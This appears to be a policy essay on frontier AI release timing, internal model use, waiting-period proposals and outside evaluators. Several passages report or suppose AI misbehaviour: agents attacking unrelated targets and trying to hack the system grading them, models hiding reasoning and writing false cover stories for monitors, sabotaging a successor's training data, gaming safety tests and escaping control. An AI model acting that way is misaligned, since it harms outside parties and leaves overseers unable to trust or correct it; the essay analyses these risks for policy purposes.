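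Rivals may also release a similar product while a careful company waits. If a rival's product is identical, society gets the results of early release anyway, so waiting protects nobody and loses the company sales. This makes waiting much less attractive to the company, but it does not make early release better for society. The rival's product could also be worse, for instance if the rival publishes the model's weights, which nobody can then withdraw.

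*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) examines who is held back when a company withholds a model. A state agency or a rich criminal group may steal a similar model or find a foreign one, while a small hospital's security team goes without. In the paper's baseline, skilled attackers take about 1.05 years on average to find a substitute, and ordinary defenders take about 1.43 years. After a year, about 39% of the attackers and 50% of the defenders would still have nothing comparable, so releasing the model then would give new capability to a larger share of defenders.

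Release would also help nearly all the unskilled criminals who had no other source. Commey compares four policies, from controlled access to publication with few restrictions, and finds that each is best under some assumptions. The substitution times are also assumptions, so the model is more useful for showing a regulator what to measure than for deciding whether to release.

Companies can have reason to slow down even when they compete. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that choose how fast to develop AI, knowing that a disaster would end the profits of both. If the risk is low, they race. If it is high enough, each firm prefers to slow down when it gets too far ahead of safety research, even if no government requires it. At intermediate levels of risk, either outcome is possible, depending partly on what each firm expects the other to do.

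In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), the best predictor of whether a player chose unsafe development was what the opponent had done in the previous round. A company that releases early may therefore lead its rivals to release early too, and assessing a single product does not account for this harm.

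## Waiting for safety when companies use models internally

In the worked example, the held-back product had no effect until the second year, but companies use frontier models internally before releasing them. Anthropic's staff used a Mythos-class model for fifteen weeks before the public got one. In such cases, delaying public release does not keep the model out of use. The delay stops outsiders from misusing the model, but also from seeing what it does.

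This lowers the value of waiting. Suppose that using a harmful product inside the company for the first year does 10 units of damage, a third of what full release would do. Waiting is then worth

3.5 − 0.3 × 10 = 0.5

and early release is better whenever withdrawal works more than half the time, instead of five times in six.

### Harm from unreleased models

METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that tests frontier models, described the general risks of unreleased models before most current models existed. *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) points out that thieves can steal an unreleased model and employees can misuse it. AI agents working inside the company could also pursue goals nobody gave them, for example by sabotaging research or copying themselves to other computers. Safety tests just before public release come too late to prevent any of this. METR adds that the public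 bears these risks without knowing about or agreeing to them, so Mizrahi's objection about consent applies to secret models as well as released ones.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), describes a 2026 incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the system that was grading them. One target was Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Nobody was hurt and the damage was small, but Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the entire internet. According to Mills, the models that attacked Hugging Face were unreleased, so withholding them from the public had not stopped them from reaching other people's computers.

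Internal models may also have fewer safeguards than public ones. Alan Chan and Sam Manning say companies have often not applied safeguards to their own use of models, as Gioino (2026) reported in *'We can't trust them completely'*.

### The size of the gap in 2026

The best public figures on the gap between companies' internal and public models are for Anthropic. Jacob Brinton calculated them in *If it's not safe for the public* from a chart in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The chart uses AECI, an index that combines results on many benchmarks into one score, and places each internal model at the date when most Anthropic employees could use it. Brinton compared internal and public models day by day from late February to late September and found an average gap of about 5 points, or 5.4 counting the period when Fable 5 was suspended.

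A point on this index means little by itself, but points can be converted into time using the trend. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) reads the recent trend in METR's chart as 29 points a year. At that rate, 5 points is about nine weeks of progress.

新智元 reports in *Anthropic最强Model 4首次曝光！RSI狂飙2倍速* (2026) that METR's appendix lists internal models Anthropic had never announced. The strongest, Model 4, finished training in September or October and scored 178.6, compared with 174.5 for the public model Opus 5.5. The gap had grown by 4 December, when Seth Lifland noted in *Seth Lifland's Shortform* (2026) that Anthropic had just mentioned an internal model with a score of 186.3, while Fable 5.2, the best publicly available model, had 179.4.

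| Comparison | Gap in points | Progress at 29 points a year |
|---|---|---|
| Two internal models and the public models that share their dates | 1.6–1.7 | About 3 weeks |
| Model 4 and Opus 5.5 | 4.1 | About 7 weeks |
| Average, late February to late September | About 5 | About 9 weeks |
| Best internal model and Fable 5.2, early December | 6.9 | About 12 weeks |

The gap jumps whenever a company finishes a stronger model and shrinks when it releases one, so the December figure does not prove that the gap is growing. Fable 5.2, for instance, scored slightly higher than Model 4 and reached the public only about six weeks after Anthropic's staff got Model 4.

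Twelve weeks also seems small given the claim by Mills's sources that the unreleased models are "far more powerful" than the public ones. Seth Lifland compares the latest gap to the one between Opus 5 and Opus 5.5, two ordinary product releases. The sources may have meant abilities that the index measures badly, since it consists mostly of tasks with clear answers. Companies can also do more than the public with the same model. The forecaster Peter Wildeford, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), thinks companies use roughly 10,000 times as much computing power on a model as ordinary users do.

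OpenAI has a gap too, but there are no comparable figures for it. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, published a chart on 22 November of how well its models predict text, and the last model on it was a November model that OpenAI had not released.

### Eli Lifland's argument against delaying only release

Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, which models how quickly AI may develop, argued in *Beware delaying public deployment* (mid-2026) that developers should not delay public release unless they also slow development and internal use. He thinks that people who worry about safety have mistakenly concentrated on public release.

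Lifland's main fear is that an AI system, or a few people who control one, will take power from everybody else. Suppose a company lets an AI system do its AI research, and the system builds a more capable successor. The first system could shape the successor's goals, so if its own goals are bad, the successor's may be too. By the time anyone considers releasing the successor, it may be able to escape, or to deceive its examiners and pass every safety test. Lifland therefore thinks it is better to intervene before the first system starts doing research.

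Delaying public release once companies are using models internally would not stop the research. Lifland thinks it would give governments less warning, give a few companies more power, and leave outside researchers with weaker models to study. He thinks giving access only to selected researchers and officials would miss most of the benefits of public release.

He concedes that early release has downsides. Holding back a model that could help with weapons probably reduces misuse in the short term, though he is unsure about the next one to five years and suspects that delay does harm in the longer run. The downside he considers "plausibly the biggest" is that rivals can use a released model to automate their own research, or train their models on its answers. That would bring dangerous systems sooner and shrink the leading company's head start. He guesses that the benefits of release are still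 greater, but says he could easily change his mind.

Some evidence supports part of this argument. METR spent 11 weeks at Anthropic and estimated that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026). So internal use is already changing what companies build next. But the speedup estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and it isn't evidence on whether one model can pass bad goals to another, so that step in Lifland's argument is still a prediction.

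The argument also counts against laws that apply only at public release. Lifland gives California's SB 53 and the EU's AI Act as examples. He also includes proposals to make developers liable for harm, because a company can avoid most lawsuits by using a model only internally. If release brings paperwork and legal risk while internal use brings neither, companies have a reason to release later. He accepts that delaying release might still be worthwhile as a first step towards delaying internal use, but wants people who support it for that reason to say so.

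### Proposals for a waiting period

Three proposals would instead restrict recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build better AI. Brinton would let companies use only publicly released models for their own research. In *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models* (2026), Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast on AI, would add a delay, allowing a model to help build its successor only after it has been public for at least 90 days.

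Patel was amending a law on frontier AI that Amodei proposes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). It would require a company to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a significantly more capable model to improve future ones, and an agency could lengthen the wait. Independent evaluators would work inside the company with roughly the same access as its employees, and the government could block internal use as well as release. The company would not have to show the model to the public while it waited.

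These rules would have had very different effects on Mythos Preview if each had been in force and Anthropic had released its models when it did.

| Rule | Earliest date for using the model to build a successor |
|---|---|
| No waiting period | 24 February 2026 |
| 14 days | 10 March |
| Amodei's 60 to 90 days | 25 April to 25 May |
| Brinton's rule, public release first | 9 June |
| Patel's 90 days of public release | 7 September |

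In practice Anthropic would not have kept to those dates. Under Patel's rule, each week before release also adds a week to the wait, so the company would have had a strong reason to launch sooner. Patel wants companies to have this incentive because he expects them to lose interest in releasing their best models. Preparing a public version slows research, each release might provoke a backlash, and being first to superintelligence would earn far more than selling today's models.

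The same incentive could lead a company to launch before its safeguards were ready. Patel says companies should take the time to build them, but his rule would punish a company for each extra week it took. A regulator could reduce this pressure by deciding when the safeguards were good enough, but it would then have to make the difficult judgments about safety that a simple 90-day rule seems to avoid.

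Anthropic has adopted a shorter wait on its own. After training each model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using the model in research on future models' capabilities, as Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. The company also delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to protect the weights from theft and to improve the model's alignment (how well its goals match its developers' intentions).

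Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, used his group's model to estimate the effects of such delays. With a wait of 60 to 90 days, AI would become able to do all AI research roughly 2 months later than otherwise, and almost all white-collar work 3.5 to 5 months later. A 14-day wait would delay these two milestones by about 2 and 4 weeks, respectively. The six-week delay to pretraining would gain only 2 or 3 days, though he thinks this estimate is slightly low, because researchers keep working while the training run is on hold.

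Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Both can be right, because Amodei was thinking about Anthropic's lead over its rivals and Lifland was thinking about when dangerous systems will arrive. Lifland's figures are the middle of a wide range of outcomes. For the longer wait, he generously assumed that it would start in January 2027 and apply to every small improvement.

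Two months is enough for evaluators to run many tests and for a citizens' panel to meet, but no legislature has produced a major AI law that quickly. A waiting period could therefore help the public judge a particular model, but only if somebody told the public about the model when the period began.

### Whether too dangerous for the public means too dangerous for research

Patel argues that a model too dangerous for the public must also be too dangerous for AI research. He compares a company that keeps such a model for its own research to someone who thinks a pit bull is too dangerous for the park and leaves it at home with the baby. He thinks the problems a company must solve before release are a subset of those it must solve before letting a model build its successor. If a company's monitoring cannot catch the model helping someone make a bioweapon, he doubts it could catch agents secretly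 tampering with the next model's training.

A model that is too easy to misuse to be released publicly might still be safe enough for research inside the company. A model that faithfully did whatever anybody asked would, if released without safeguards, help a terrorist as readily as a nurse. Inside the company, a few hundred vetted researchers could use it to improve its successor, and it would not tamper with anything because it would do only what they asked. The company would still have to prevent theft and misuse by its own staff, but a few hundred employees are easier to watch than hundreds of millions of customers, one of whom may try thousands of prompts until something works.

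A model could also pass the public test and fail the internal one. For example, it might refuse every request about weapons but, when working on AI research for days at a time, secretly change training data so that its successor will share its goals. Customers who ask it for recipes and spreadsheets would never notice. Ninety days of public use might not reveal the problem either, particularly because Patel would allow public versions to refuse frontier AI research, the work he considers most dangerous.

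Monitoring internal use is different too. A classifier can look for dangerous subjects in a customer's request, but sabotage in a training program may look like an ordinary line of code. Being good at detecting one is weak evidence of being able to detect the other.

Patel's argument is much stronger when a company holds a model back because it can't control it. Mills's sources gave reasons of this kind, saying that the most advanced internal models had become hard or impossible to contain in tests, and that some hid their reasoning or wrote a false "cover story" for the people monitoring them. A company that believed this about a model would have at least as much reason to keep it out of its own research as to keep it from customers. Yet some staff were debating whether to reserve such models for internal use. A company that withholds a model should therefore have to explain whether it is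 worried about what customers would do with the model or about what the model itself would do, because only the first worry is a good reason to withhold the model from customers while still using it internally.

### The case for stopping

The insiders who want companies to stop training new models doubt that anyone can control such models. One researcher told Mills that models smarter than people "will in fact be able to trick us successfully". If so, a waiting period would only postpone the problem, because evaluators might learn nothing reliable, however long they had.

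Lifland also wants to pause research on more capable AI as soon as possible, partly to gain time and partly to convince China that the United States is serious. He would then try to negotiate an international slowdown. If China seemed determined to race regardless, he would resume development as slowly as possible without losing to China.

Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, thinks the technology will do great good, and believes that companies can build it safely. He and Lifland disagree mainly about how long safety research will take. Lifland expects it to need many years, far longer than America's lead over China, so slowing down only in America could not provide enough time. Amodei seems to think that a slower pace in democratic countries could provide most of the time needed, and has written that even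 an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Neither has evidence that could settle the question, because nobody has yet made a superintelligent system safe or measured how far away that is.

A pause has an advantage for public debate that neither man emphasises. If companies stopped building stronger models but kept releasing the ones they had, the public would catch up with what companies use internally, and people would be debating the strongest systems that existed. The public would know no more than before if companies kept those models secret during the pause.

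### What public models teach about unseen ones

Premise 3 is that lessons from today's systems carry over to the systems that need governing. OpenAI's original case for gradual release assumed that the public would encounter each system before a much stronger one arrived. If companies keep the systems that most need rules for internal use, the public can learn about those systems only by analogy with released models.

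The analogy works for some questions because, with a gap of nine weeks, people are usually judging models closely related to the internal ones. Someone who lets a public agent work alone for a day and finds an invented result in its report has learned something that probably applies to the next model too. Nine weeks is also short compared with the time it takes to make a law. By the time the EU's duties for general-purpose models began to apply, the public had used several generations of chatbots.

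Looking only at public models can still mislead people about the speed of AI progress. In his discussion of METR's report, Mowshowitz (thezvi) observed that someone who did so could argue that Mythos was a single jump and that progress had otherwise continued at its old rate. He thinks the internal models make that argument untenable. dprkay draws the milder conclusion that the same data also fit a jump at Mythos followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate. Either way, people who saw only public models in the summer of 2026 had reason to underestimate how fast AI was improving. The public already expected slower progress than experts did, and the missing information made that mistake worse.

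Public models could also mislead people about oversight. A customer who reads the reasoning that a public model displays may conclude that supervisors would notice a dangerous plan. If Mills's sources are right about internal models, that conclusion is wrong for the systems where it matters most. On a related point, Amodei thinks that trying to solve the alignment problems of 2023's chatbots would have been like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria, whereas current models offer a great deal to learn from. If engineers could learn so little about today's agents from those chatbots, voters who used them to write emails probably learned no more.

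The public can learn some things about internal models from the news. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude for the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and readers learned from the coverage that internal models were extraordinarily good at mathematics. But a company can announce a proof and stay silent about a failed safety test, so people who know about internal models mainly from such announcements will understand their abilities better than their faults.

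When public models are only a few weeks behind internal ones and are the same kind of model, using them probably informs the debate more than it misleads. This becomes less likely the longer companies withhold their best models. If companies stopped releasing them, the gap between public and internal models would grow by about 29 points a year at the recent rate, which is more than four times the December gap. People's experience of old chatbots could then make them confident about systems they knew nothing about.

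### Whether evaluators can stand in for public experience

Amodei's proposal relies on evaluators to see what the public cannot. He compares them to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators. METR's record suggests that outsiders can challenge a company's claims. In May, METR (2026) found that one of Anthropic's risk reports did not adequately support its conclusion about automated AI research, partly because it relied on a small and poorly designed staff survey.

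In the public version of its August risk report, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version put the central estimate just under two and added that exceeding it "seems plausible". METR calculated from the private figures that one of the company's main indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97. The public version contained nothing false, but it would have left readers with the wrong impression. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of 15 July was low, but also considered it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

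The public learned this in November, about three months after the original report. The public also had to take much of METR's work on trust. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other AI developers. METR could disclose that material had been redacted and whether its conclusions depended on that material, but not what the material contained. METR also lacked unrestricted access to the unreleased models. When four companies let METR test internal models for an earlier report, each could decide what non-public evidence METR disclosed, but not what METR concluded.

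Even with better access, researchers would still lack a settled way to measure whether an AI system might try to escape human control, a problem Ajeya Cotra of METR raised in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026). Financial auditors, by contrast, can check a company's accounts because accountants agree on how to measure profit. A model may also do well on a safety test only because training taught it to game such tests. Cotra worries that people are talking about auditing before the science can support it. Until there are standards, an evaluator's verdict is an expert opinion, and other experts need the evidence to challenge it. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that ordinary abilities are also getting harder to measure, even in public models.

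Companies have started to publish more themselves. In September, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed tracking how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee the company's AI agents and how the company divides its computing power. In December, Jared Kaplan's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) released Anthropic's figures on how well its models predict text, which companies seldom share. These measurements are useful for judging the pace of development, but they come from the company, and Kaplan notes that the prediction figures leave out the effects of post-training.

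Evaluators and published figures can substitute for public experience on questions about danger, because customers learn little from everyday use about risks such as whether a model would sabotage its successor. They are a poor substitute on questions about how people want to live with AI, which often depend on effects that appear only with wide use. Those questions matter less for a model that only its developer uses, but they become more important if the developer decides to sell it.

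The law does not yet guarantee even the published figures. SB 53 requires a report before public release only for models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. According to 机器之心, Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, said that most of the Claude models released in 2026 used less than that in a single training run, including some that advanced the frontier. Whether the requirement covers them depends on how the law adds up computing from different stages of training. A rule based on what a model can do, applied when a company's staff first use it widely, would avoid that problem and also cover models the company never intended to release.
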